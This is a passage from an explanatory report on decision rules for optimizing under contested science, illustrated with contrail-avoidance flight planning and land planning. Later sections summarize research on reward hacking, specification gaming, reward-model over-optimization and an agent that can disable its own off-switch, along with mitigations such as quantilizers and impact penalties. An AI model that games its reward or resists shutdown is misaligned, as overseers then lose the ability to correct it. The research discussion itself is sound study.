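A designer who uses maximin should therefore normally compare total outcomes, unless there is a reason to treat warming that a detour causes as worse than warming that it fails to prevent. An airline that expects blame only for warming it causes may well see it that way, but that is a value judgement and somebody should write it down.

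### Smallest maximum regret

To use *minimax regret*, the designer finds each action's largest regret and selects the action for which it is smallest:

regret(action, model) = best saving available under the model − saving(action, model)

This rule also needs no weights, and it doesn't favour inaction, because doing nothing when model 1 is right wastes 100 tonnes. It is useful when two camps have to agree, because neither can later show that the partial reroute was more than 30 tonnes worse than the best option.

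Minimax regret can make the choice depend on options nobody would take. For example, a fourth option, a very wide detour, might save 140 tonnes under model 1 and add 200 under model 2. It would have the lowest expected value, the worst worst case and the largest regret of the four actions. But including it raises the best result under model 1 from 100 to 140, which raises the partial reroute's largest regret to 70. The full reroute's largest regret is still 40, so it becomes the preferred choice. This violates the principle decision theorists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

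Defenders of regret can reply that the wide detour is relevant because it shows how much there was to gain. That is a fair point about a person looking back on a choice, but it is less convincing for software that generates thousands of candidate routes, where a change to the search settings could change which route is chosen even if the science stays the same. Anyone who uses regret in a planner should settle on a procedure for listing candidates before scoring any of them.

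### Ranges of weights and acceptable outcomes

People who find a single weight too precise and the worst case too pessimistic can use an *ambiguity-averse* rule, which treats doubt about the weights as a reason for caution. One such rule, MaxMinEU, finds each action's lowest expected value across a range of weights and selects the action for which this is highest. If model 1's weight could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the full reroute's lowest expected value is 16 tonnes and the partial reroute's is 19, so the rule selects the partial reroute. If the range is 10% to 90%, both values are negative and the rule selects making no change. The rule is equivalent to maximin when the range is 0% to 100%, and to maximizing expected value when the range is a single weight.

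The width of the range is now the arbitrary choice, but this is still an improvement in practice because experts who will never agree on 50% may agree that 5% is too low.

*Satisficing* means setting a standard and accepting any action that meets it. If a detour has to save at least 50 tonnes under model 1 and lose no more than 20 under model 2, only the partial reroute qualifies. The method works well when the threshold comes from outside the analysis, as a legal limit does. Otherwise the designer has to invent one, and small changes to it can matter a lot. If the permitted loss is 10 tonnes instead of 20, nothing qualifies.

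*Robust* satisficing asks for acceptable results across a wide range of models or futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, raise two challenges to it. First, it may rely on hidden probabilities. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds gives each future equal weight, and the operations researchers who proposed an early version in 1972 said it was equivalent to assuming equal probabilities. Second, wanting robustness doesn't explain why anyone should settle for "acceptable". Martin Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, instead selects the action that is best under the largest share of possible weights. In the invented example, that is the full reroute, which is best under about 55% of the weights.

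Both challenges seem sound, but the method is still useful. A designer can count futures and state that each gets equal weight. The designer can also use the threshold to remove bad options before choosing the best of the rest.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an action stops being good enough:

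robustness(action) = the largest error at which the action still meets the requirement

The designer selects the action that tolerates the largest error. For the invented flight, suppose the true state of the world lies on a scale from 0, where model 2 is right, to 1, where model 1 is right, and savings change evenly in between. Suppose also that the best estimate is 0.8 and the flight must save at least 10 tonnes. The full reroute meets that requirement down to 0.36, and the partial reroute meets it down to 0.29. The designer chooses the partial reroute because it tolerates the larger error. If the requirement is 40 tonnes, the limits are 0.57 for the full reroute and 0.65 for the partial one, so the designer chooses the full reroute.

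A more ambitious requirement therefore favours the bolder detour and leaves less room for error. The designer can do this calculation without assigning probabilities or setting an outer limit on how wrong the estimate could be.

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, objects mainly that it searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. The search stops at the first failure, so an action that fails only in a small region near the estimate can score lower than one that works only near the estimate. Sniedovich has also shown that the calculation is mathematically a form of maximin, applied to the neighbourhood of the estimate. Ben-Haim answers that the method isn't a worst-case analysis in the usual sense, because it looks for adequate outcomes and never considers the worst case over all possibilities.

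Ben-Haim answers the objection about the label better than the one about locality. Info-gap is useful for testing a decent estimate, such as the fuel a detour will burn, but not for choosing between models that conflict on whether a contrail warms or cools, because the result depends on which model supplied the starting point.

### Robust Decision Making as a procedure

All of these rules take the list of actions as given. Robust Decision Making, or RDM, which researchers at RAND developed, is mainly a procedure for improving the list. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with planning around a single best-estimate future. It works roughly like this:

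1. Write down the goals, the candidate plans, the uncertain inputs and the models that connect them.
2. Simulate each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs, called futures.
3. Find out what the failures have in common. Software can search for a short description, such as "the detour does harm when the humid layer is deep and the forecast is more than a day old".
4. Repair the plan so that it copes with those conditions, or add a trigger for changing course when they appear.
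5. Test the repaired plan again, including on futures chosen to break it, and compare what remains.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application, in which Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for cleaner technology. The researchers used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent a much larger set. All of them reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The researchers then varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people differed in which technologies they preferred and either technologies became much cheaper as more people used them or users learned about them by trying them.

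A result like this is more useful than a bare ranking because it gives the two sides something specific to check. It also doesn't depend on anyone's probability estimates. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) goes further and argues that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change.

Robust decision making (RDM) still leaves the final choice open. Its developers usually recommend a plan with small regret across a wide range of futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret must be. They also judged in 2020 that the method was too new to have a track record. RDM does not require anyone to assign probabilities, but someone still has to choose the ranges of the inputs. Testing plans against simulated futures also will not reveal a flaw that all those futures share.

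#### A planner repaired for misplaced forecasts

The flight planner in *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* is a good example of finding and repairing a failure, though its designers did not call their work robust decision making (RDM). Forecasts often misplace humid regions slightly, so an aircraft that descends only briefly to avoid a forecast region can climb back into the real one. To address this, the planner requires at least 90 minutes between altitude changes.

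The designers tested the longer minimum on 5,000 flights on each of 12 days in 2019 and compared it with a minimum of 10 minutes. The detours covered about 30% of the contrail warming an hour's flight from the forecast region with the short minimum, and about 70% with the long one. With forecasts 42 to 48 hours old, the long minimum raised the overall cut in contrail warming from below 60% to above 70%. The gain was about 10 percentage points with forecasts 8 to 24 hours old, the range that matters most to airlines. Extra fuel use stayed below 0.4%.

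The direction of the detour also mattered. Detours into air too warm for contrails to form worked almost perfectly even with two-day-old forecasts, while others lost about half their effect. Neither feature would help with a humid region that the forecast missed completely, or with a contrail model that miscalculates the warming.

### Limiting each flight's risk of harm

In a July 2026 study, Borella, Steer and colleagues compared three ways to plan the same 1,747 transatlantic flights, flown on 12 days across the seasons of 2024. Without any rerouting, contrails made up 18% of the flights' predicted climate impact.

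Two of these flights, which also appeared in the earlier sensitivity tests, show why the method matters. Under the default forecast, a detour would save an estimated 125 tonnes for flight A (New York to London) and 151 tonnes for flight B (London to Newark), so B looked like the better candidate. But when Borella, Steer and colleagues combined all the forecasts and model settings, A's detour never did harm, while B's did harm in 40.3% of cases and saved only about 25 tonnes on average. In the least favourable forecast, B's detour added about 210 tonnes.

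Expected value still favours rerouting flight B, because 25 is more than zero. A limit on the risk of harm rules it out. The three strategies handle this conflict differently:

- The *risk-unaware* planner finds the best route for one forecast and flies it if the predicted benefit is positive.
- The *risk-informed* planner finds the same route, then estimates the chance that it does harm. If the chance is above a set limit, the aircraft keeps its original route.
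- The *risk-optimised* planner finds a route for each of the 50 forecasts and tests each route against all 50. It discards those above the risk limit and selects the one with the highest average benefit.

| Strategy and risk limit | Uncertainty included | Flights rerouted | Average benefit compared with the risk-unaware planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-unaware, no limit | None | 672 | – |
| Risk-informed, 5% | Weather and contrail settings | 303 | −13% |
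| Risk-informed, 0% | Weather and contrail settings | 164 | −38% |
| Risk-informed, 0% | Weather only | 238 | −24% |
| Risk-optimised, 0% | Weather only | 1,058 | +52% |

A 5% limit loses little benefit because most of the risky detours had small benefits. Lowering the limit from 5% to zero loses much more. The two cautious strategies can be compared fairly using the two rows that include only weather, where the risk-optimised planner saves 62,153 tonnes and the risk-informed one saves 31,144, about half as much.

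The difference comes from having more routes to choose from. When the risk-informed planner rejects a detour, the aircraft goes back to its original route. The risk-optimised planner can look for a safer detour, and it found one for flight B. Its 50 candidate routes passed north of the humid region, south of it or underneath, and the routes with the highest average benefit were also the only ones with a risk below 5%.

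The 52% gain comes from judging many routes by their average over 50 forecasts, whereas the risk-unaware planner uses a single forecast picked arbitrarily. The gain shouldn't be credited to caution, because a risk limit can only remove options. A planner that selected the highest average without any risk limit would do at least as well on average. Using the same forecasts to select and score the routes also tends to inflate the selected routes' scores. The simulation let aircraft fly freely in the horizontal plane, so crowded airspace would offer fewer good alternatives, and calculating 50 routes per flight needs far more computing.

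#### What a risk of zero leaves out

A risk of zero means none of the simulated cases showed harm. Even if the 50 forecasts represent the real uncertainty perfectly, finding no harmful case among 50 is compatible with a true risk of up to about 6%. Scientists don't know whether the forecasts do represent it, because they have few direct observations of how much individual contrails warm the planet.

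Besides efficacy and the structure of CoCiP, the study left out overlap between neighbouring contrails and how the effects of nitrogen oxides and water vapour vary with place and weather. The researchers also used forecasts at most 12 hours old, newer than airlines would usually have. Borella, Steer and colleagues say researchers need to address the omitted uncertainties before airlines avoid contrails on a large scale.

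Calling zero tolerance a "no-regret" policy can mislead readers who know the term from decision theory. Such a policy limits harm from acting but ignores harm from not acting. In the invented example, keeping the original route satisfies the policy but has the largest regret of any option.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A risk limit on each flight may be unnecessary for a large fleet. Suppose each detour saves 25 tonnes on average, but weather errors give the result a standard deviation of 100 tonnes. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single detour has a 40% chance of doing harm, about the same as flight B's. A hundred such detours save 2,500 tonnes on average, and if their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 1,000 tonnes. The chance that they do net harm is then about 0.6%, and for a thousand detours it is practically zero.

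Now suppose that all the detours depend on the same disputed model. A thousand full reroutes from the invented example save 100,000 tonnes if model 1 is right and add 40,000 if model 2 is right. At equal weights, the chance of harm is 50% for one flight and still 50% for a thousand. If both kinds of error are present, the standard deviation of the average saving per flight is

√(shared² + independent² ÷ number of flights)

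The gap between +100 and −40 amounts to a shared standard deviation of 70 tonnes. Combining this with independent weather errors of 100 tonnes per flight gives a standard deviation of 122 tonnes for one flight and about 70 for the average of a thousand flights, and adding more flights cannot bring it below 70.

Real weather errors lie in between. Flights that cross the Atlantic on the same night may all depend on the forecast for one humid region, so errors average out much less over a thousand flights on one night than over a thousand spread across a winter.

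An error in the estimate of contrail efficacy would affect a whole fleet. Borella, Steer and colleagues found that if efficacy were 0.10 instead of 0.42, the benefit of their risk-informed strategy with a 5% limit would fall by about 80%. The number of flights worth rerouting would change much less, so airlines would still fly most of the detours. A risk limit per flight doesn't account for this error, because all 3,550 estimates for every flight use the same efficacy.

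A risk limit and a hedge solve different problems. A limit per flight makes sense early in a programme, when a few visible failures could end it, or when an airline has to justify each detour. Across a large fleet, a planner with zero tolerance gives up 38% of the expected benefit to remove errors that would mostly have cancelled out.

A *hedge* is a choice that limits the loss whichever model is right. Giving every flight the partial reroute is a hedge, because it saves 70 tonnes per flight under model 1 and adds 15 under model 2. Fully rerouting half the flights and leaving the rest alone is a worse hedge, because it saves only 50 tonnes per flight under model 1 and adds 20 under model 2. If 27% of flights take the full reroute and 73% take the partial one, the fleet saves an average of 78 tonnes per flight under model 1 and adds 22 under model 2. The largest regret is then 22 tonnes per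 flight, compared with 30 if every flight takes the partial reroute.

Hedging also lowers the expected saving, from 30 tonnes per flight for the full reroute to about 28 for the mix when the models are weighted equally. That seems a small reduction in return for protection against a shared mistake, but it would be larger if model 1 deserved most of the weight.

### Planning one route under several climate estimates

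A planner can also hedge within a single route by scoring it under more than one estimate of its climate effect. Simorgh, Soler and colleagues (2024) tried this with two estimates in *Concept of robust climate-friendly flight planning under multiple climate impact estimates*. The two estimates used the same formulas to convert weather into warming, but one used weather from a coarse climate model and the other from a finer reconstruction of past weather. They also used different methods to identify contrail-forming air.

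The researchers first planned each flight with one estimate and scored the route with the other. On a flight from Warsaw to Rennes, the route planned with the climate model produced contrails that cooled according to that model but warmed according to the reconstruction. On a flight from Palermo to London, the route planned with the reconstruction produced contrails that cooled according to the reconstruction but warmed according to the climate model. Much of the disagreement came from differences in humidity and in the heat leaving the Earth, which the formulas use to calculate whether a daytime contrail warms or cools.

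They then gave the planner both estimates at once and had it minimize

operating cost + *a* × average warming + *b* × variance between the estimates

where *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. With *b* at zero, the Palermo route reduced warming under both estimates by similar amounts. The Warsaw route also reduced warming under both, but it relied heavily on the more optimistic estimate, so a large gap remained. Raising *b* narrowed the gap and gave up some of the average benefit. Operating costs rose by about 6% on the Warsaw flight and 10% on the Palermo flight, mostly because the researchers put a very high weight on climate. Planning with both estimates cost about as much as planning with one. They had picked these two flights to show the disagreement, but a test on 95 flights from the same day gave similar results.

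Penalizing variance can backfire because it penalizes better-than-average outcomes as well as worse ones. It could rank a route that saves 10 tonnes under both estimates above one that saves 20 under one estimate and 120 under the other, even though the second route saves more under each. Designers can prevent this by first removing any route that saves less than another route under every estimate.

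The hedge also protects only against disagreements between the two estimates. Simorgh and colleagues used the same formulas for both, so a mistake in those formulas would affect both scores and leave the variance unchanged. This matters more than usual here because much of the predicted benefit came from sending aircraft to places where their contrails should cool the planet. Borella, Steer and colleagues counted only warming contrails when they planned routes, to avoid rerouting flights to create cooling ones. That gives up some possible benefit but makes a wrong prediction less harmful. If an aircraft avoids a contrail that would not have warmed the planet much, it has mostly wasted some fuel, whereas a contrail made deliberately to cool the planet could warm it.

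## Limiting how hard an uncertain objective is pursued

Expected value, regret and similar rules all pick the action with the best score, so they remain exposed to the optimizer's curse. Designers can correct the scores or limit how hard the system pursues them.

### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse*: the option with the highest estimate is probably overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose *n* options have exactly the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The expected error of the highest estimate is

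∫ v × n × F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(v) dv

where f is the bell curve and F(v) is the chance that a single error is below v. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's results, which are 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For 100 options the integral comes to 2.51.

If ten candidate routes each save 20 tonnes and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the highest estimate will be about 35 tonnes. With 100 candidates, it will be about 45. Choosing the route with the highest estimate does no harm in itself, since all the routes are equally good, but the airline will report about twice the real benefit. The planner may also reject a better route, such as a well-measured detour that reliably saves 30 tonnes, for one that seems to save 45 but really saves 20.

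The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on normal distributions. The selected option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the selected option's average overestimate can't be negative.

Real differences between the options weaken the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their example of three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but the expected overestimate is still 0.54 standard deviations, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave the overestimate as 0.22.

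Errors shared by all the options have a different effect. If the planner uses the same contrail efficacy for every route, an error in that value scales every contrail saving by the same factor, so it has little influence on which detour the planner prefers. It can still make a detour look better than not rerouting the flight. Weather errors differ from route to route, so the large saving that a single forecast predicted for flight B is probably a case of the curse.

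#### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the analyst expected beforehand, the *prior*. With bell curves, the calculation is

corrected estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + noise²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true savings across routes and the noise is that of the estimate's error. Suppose similar detours save 20 tonnes on average, with a spread of 5. A northern route has an estimate of 45 tonnes with a noise of 10, so w is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 25. A southern route has an estimate of 32 with a noise of 2, so w is 0.86 and the corrected estimate is about 30. The planner now prefers the southern route. If both estimates had the same noise, the correction would lower the promised benefit without changing the ranking.

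Shrinking estimates toward a prior removes the optimizer's curse if the prior and the noise distribution are correct. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get those distributions, and for a contested objective there may be no good source.

A systematic error makes this worse. Suppose the contrail model overestimates the savings from a certain kind of detour by 30 tonnes, so a detour that saves 10 tonnes is estimated to save 40. With weather noise of 10 tonnes, shrinkage lowers the estimate to 24. Averaging many forecasts might cut the noise to 2 tonnes, but shrinkage would then lower the estimate only to 37, because less weather noise weakens the correction without removing the model's error. Counting model error as part of the noise would help, but the designer would need a rough idea of how large that error is.

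### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is a broader warning about using measures as targets. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, which says that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists four variants of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished.

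- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting high scores also selects high errors. The optimizer's curse works this way.
- *Extremal*: the measure follows the goal over the usual range and departs from it at extremes. Larger reserves usually hold more species, but the largest reserve a budget can buy consists of the cheapest land.
- *Causal*: the measure accompanies the goal without producing it. High blood sugar may partly be a sign of severe illness, in which case lowering it does not make the patient less ill.
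- *Adversarial*: other people manipulate the measure. Political parties that write angrier posts because Facebook's formula rewards them are an example.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that these problems tend to appear in order as optimization increases, with regressional problems first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Good results from a cautious pilot are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform once it optimizes much harder or people have reasons to game it.

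El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether hard optimization is useless or harmful depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a bug gives one candidate in 1,000 an absurdly high estimate. A search of ten candidates has a 1% chance of including one of these errors, while a search of 10,000 will almost certainly include one. If very good options are more common than very large errors, further optimization stays useful, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign. A designer can look for large errors by checking the highest-scoring options, rather than a random sample, against independent measurements.

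### What an incomplete objective leaves out

An objective can also fail because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The system's objective covers only J of the attributes (J < L), and the system keeps optimizing until it can't improve that objective any further.

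They prove that this eventually pushes total value below any level one cares to name, whichever J attributes the designer chose, under two main assumptions:

1. For every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Steadily diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.
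2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose, using invented values, that revenue and engagement start at 2 and the others at 6, for a total of 16. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement can at first raise the total, which reaches 20 if all four get to 5. It then keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until both are at 0 and revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1. If cutting diversity and well-being below zero freed up more resources, the total could fall without limit.

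When the science is contested, an objective is more likely to omit something important, because researchers may not yet know that it matters. A land planner that scores only birds and carbon will spend none of its budget on soil fungi, and may clear them away to make room for what it does score. But the theorem describes optimization carried to its limit, and gives no general figure for how soon the harm begins. The theorem is much more relevant to a system that manages a region's land for decades than to one that moves aircraft up or down by 2,000 feet.

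Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that updating the objective can help. If the system might destroy resources for trivial gains, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. If it wastes nothing, designers can list the J attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, let the system run briefly, and then choose again. Total value rises at each step as long as the system changes the world slowly relative to the updates. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most valuable attributes add equal value per extra unit of resource, which in the recommender example happens when all four reach 5. If the system could also hold every unlisted attribute constant, designers could eventually reach the best possible state by repeatedly pairing the most and least valuable attributes as its objective.

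Designers can only do this if they know which attributes matter most at the moment, and ecologists often disagree about that for biodiversity.

### Choosing a good option instead of the best

A simple way to limit optimization is to select from the high-scoring options without always taking the top one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* using *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and a second model picks the one with the highest score. In the softer version, the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random when λ is zero and always goes to the top-scoring answer when λ is very large.

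The paper's experiment used 60,000 responses from a small language model to one prompt, with the score made misleading only for the top 5%, where higher scores meant worse answers. As n grew, the true quality of the selected answer rose and then fell. With n at about 50 or more, the best setting of λ gave about 10% more true quality than always taking the top score. The paper also proves that for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which makes the right setting easier to find.

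*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar benefit in an experiment on models that control robots, but too much restraint reduced it. Robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely with no selection among candidate actions. With 75 candidates, moderately soft selection raised this by about 8–9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

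Khalaf and colleagues needed some measurements of true quality to find the right λ. A contrail planner could get some of these measurements from satellite observations. A land planner might wait decades to learn how its choices turned out, and ecologists could still disagree about whether the outcome was good.

#### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits harm without such measurements, by staying close to ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The designer needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary practice, such as the routes that human dispatchers choose. A quantilizer then works like this:

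1. Rank the actions by their score on the objective.
2. Keep the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of ordinary behaviour.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how common it ordinarily is.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in ordinary practice. If the objective omits some cost that is never negative, then

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour

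Suppose one ordinary route in 10,000 causes a hidden harm of 1,000 tonnes, which averages 0.1 tonnes per flight. The expected hidden harm is then at most 1 tonne per flight with q at 10%, and at most 10 tonnes with q at 1%. A maximizer might choose the bad route every time and cause 1,000 tonnes per flight. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets a higher expected score under the same cap on how much more likely any action can become.

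The experimental results are mixed. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the system that maximized it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q at 1% also did much better at hopping than imitation of the human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two was the only task in which the theory guaranteed a limit on harm. Carey notes that a quantilizer trained on limited recordings only approximates the one in the theorem.

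The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. A quantilizer built in 2007 from the dosing records of a hospital that practised tight blood-sugar control would have treated a target of 80–110 mg/dL as ordinary. Its expected harm would be at most ten times that of current practice, but that is a weak limit if current practice is itself harmful. Actions that are ordinary individually can also be unusual together. Dispatchers often send a flight a little lower, but sending every flight to the same altitude on the same night would be unusual.

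Repeated choices weaken the limit too. If ten decisions build on one another, as in a land plan, a 10% quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A designer can reduce this problem by applying the method to whole plans instead of each step, but then needs a realistic distribution of plans to sample from.

### Penalizing disagreement among reward models

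A *reward model* is a learned model that scores an AI system's outputs in place of human judges. Designers can train several and treat their disagreement as a warning. A *worst-case* ensemble uses the lowest of the scores. An *uncertainty-weighted* ensemble uses

average score − λ × variance between the models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that the worst-case version can reduce performance because it is so conservative. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalizes answers unlike the model's typical ones, where the reward model is less reliable.

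Averaging only removes errors that the models don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic for J models whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above 2. In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5. As the correlation approaches 1, the models stop disagreeing, but their average error stays as large as a single model's.

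The scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every model overrates long answers by five points, the scores look just as they would if long answers really were five points better.

Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate answers per problem. Using all five models instead of one reduced how much they overrated the selected answer. It also raised the share of selected answers that were correct, but only by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Neither the worst-case score nor the uncertainty penalty produced a share distinguishable from the plain average's. This is evidence that ensembles help a little, but it covers only one kind of task and a small language model that got just 3% of its answers right.

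An ensemble may do worse on contested science. Ten networks trained on CoCiP's simulated contrails would probably agree with each other even where CoCiP is wrong, so the penalty for disagreement would be smallest where it is most needed. Disagreement is also easier to find where several research groups have published competing results, so a penalty could steer a system away from well-studied options towards ones that only one group has examined.

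Outside evidence can expose shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent measurements of true quality are enough in principle, but their test, which used 80 problems, was too imprecise and would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers. Satellites can provide one outside check on contrail models.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

A system can also hold back by avoiding actions that would make a different goal much easier or harder to achieve later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call this *attainable utility preservation*. They give the system a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and subtract a penalty from its reward:

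adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Qᵢ(a) is how well the system could do on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do after doing nothing for one step instead. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, partly so that the system has less reason to prevent people from switching it off.

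Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the system could reach its target either by pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner or by taking a path that left the crate movable. They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough to avoid the side effects, which is surprising because none of them involved crates. The basic version failed a test in which it could disable its own off-switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and the benefit of disabling the switch came later. The researchers propose simulating several steps ahead to fix this. The penalty also needs tuning, because with λ above 1 the system never finished its task.

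This approach suits contested science in one respect, because designers don't need to know which target future scientists will prefer. It would discourage a land planner from draining a peat bog, because that would rule out many later goals, but it would do less to discourage an aircraft's one-off detour around humid air. But the system needs a scientific model to predict which goals will remain achievable. If that model omits soil fungi, the system won't be penalized for destroying them.

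Penalizing changes relative to doing nothing also causes a problem when a species is already dying out. Waiting would incur no penalty, although it may rule out more options than any action would, and saving the species would count as a large change. A designer could instead compare each action with a planned level of protection, but choosing that level is a value judgement.

### When holding back costs more than it saves

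All these limits discard some good options along with the bad ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argues that the same optimization produces both exploits and real discoveries. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that players suspected the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. If human players would choose such a move once in 10,000 times, a 10% quantilizer trained on their games would choose it at most once in 1,000.

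AlphaGo could optimize hard for winning because the rules of Go define it exactly. A contested objective has no such definition, but it can still be roughly right. Suppose full optimization gains 100 units if the objective is right, and a limited version gains 60. If the objective is wrong, full optimization loses L units and the limited version loses a tenth of that. With a 90% chance that the objective is right, the limit gives up an expected 0.9 × 40 = 36 units and saves 0.1 × 0.9 × L, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 400. Holding back therefore makes sense when the possible loss is several times the possible gain, especially if the loss is irreversible.

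Carey proves that when the hidden loss from any action has a known maximum, the best guarantee comes from either optimizing fully or imitating ordinary behaviour, never from a quantilizer in between. Full optimization has the better guarantee if it outscores ordinary behaviour by more than the maximum hidden loss minus the average hidden loss of ordinary behaviour.

The strongest contrails seem to meet that condition. The New York to London detour, for example, stayed worthwhile even at a contrail efficacy of 0.10. Rejecting it as too uncertain would almost certainly do more harm than flying it. The case for full optimization is much weaker for marginal contrails, where errors can easily exceed the predicted saving, and weaker still for land plans that could cause an extinction.

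Designers who can measure outcomes can also increase the search gradually. An airline could let its planner compare 10 routes per flight, then 30, then 100, and use satellites to check how much contrail formation each setting prevents. If the predicted benefit keeps rising while the measured benefit levels off, the extra search is mostly finding routes whose benefit the model overestimates.

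## Working out which research is worth its cost

Checking a planner against satellites costs money, as does any other study of a disputed model. A study is worth funding if its possible results would change enough decisions to repay its cost. Designers can estimate this before anyone collects data, using the same models, weights and savings they use to choose a route.

### Perfect, partial and sample information

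The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the gain from learning everything uncertain before choosing. The *expected value of partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one uncertain input exactly, such as the extra fuel a detour will burn. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the gain from a realistic study, which will be imperfect. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard formulas, which look like this for tonnes saved:

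EVPI = E[maxₐ saving(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[saving(a, θ)]

EVPPI = E[maxₐ E[saving(a, θ) | φ]] − maxₐ E[saving(a, θ)]

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[saving(a, θ) | y]] − maxₐ E[saving(a, θ)]

Here a is an action, θ is everything uncertain, φ is the single input and y is the study's result. E is a probability-weighted average, and maxₐ means choosing the best action. Each formula gives the designer's expected value with the information minus the expected value of choosing now. The study's net value is its EVSI minus its cost.

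A study can't be worth more than exact knowledge of what it measures, so the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is never larger than the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), as *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) notes. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper limit on both. *Beyond expected values* (2023) recommends calculating the EVPI even when the planned measurements will be far from perfect, because a study that costs more than the EVPI can't be worth doing.

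In the invented rerouting example, the full reroute has the best average saving, 30 tonnes, when the two models are weighted equally. A designer who knew which model was right would take the full reroute under model 1 and save 100 tonnes, or keep the original route under model 2 and save nothing. Those savings average 50 tonnes, so perfect information is worth 50 − 30 = 20 tonnes per decision.

Now suppose a test identifies the right model 80% of the time.

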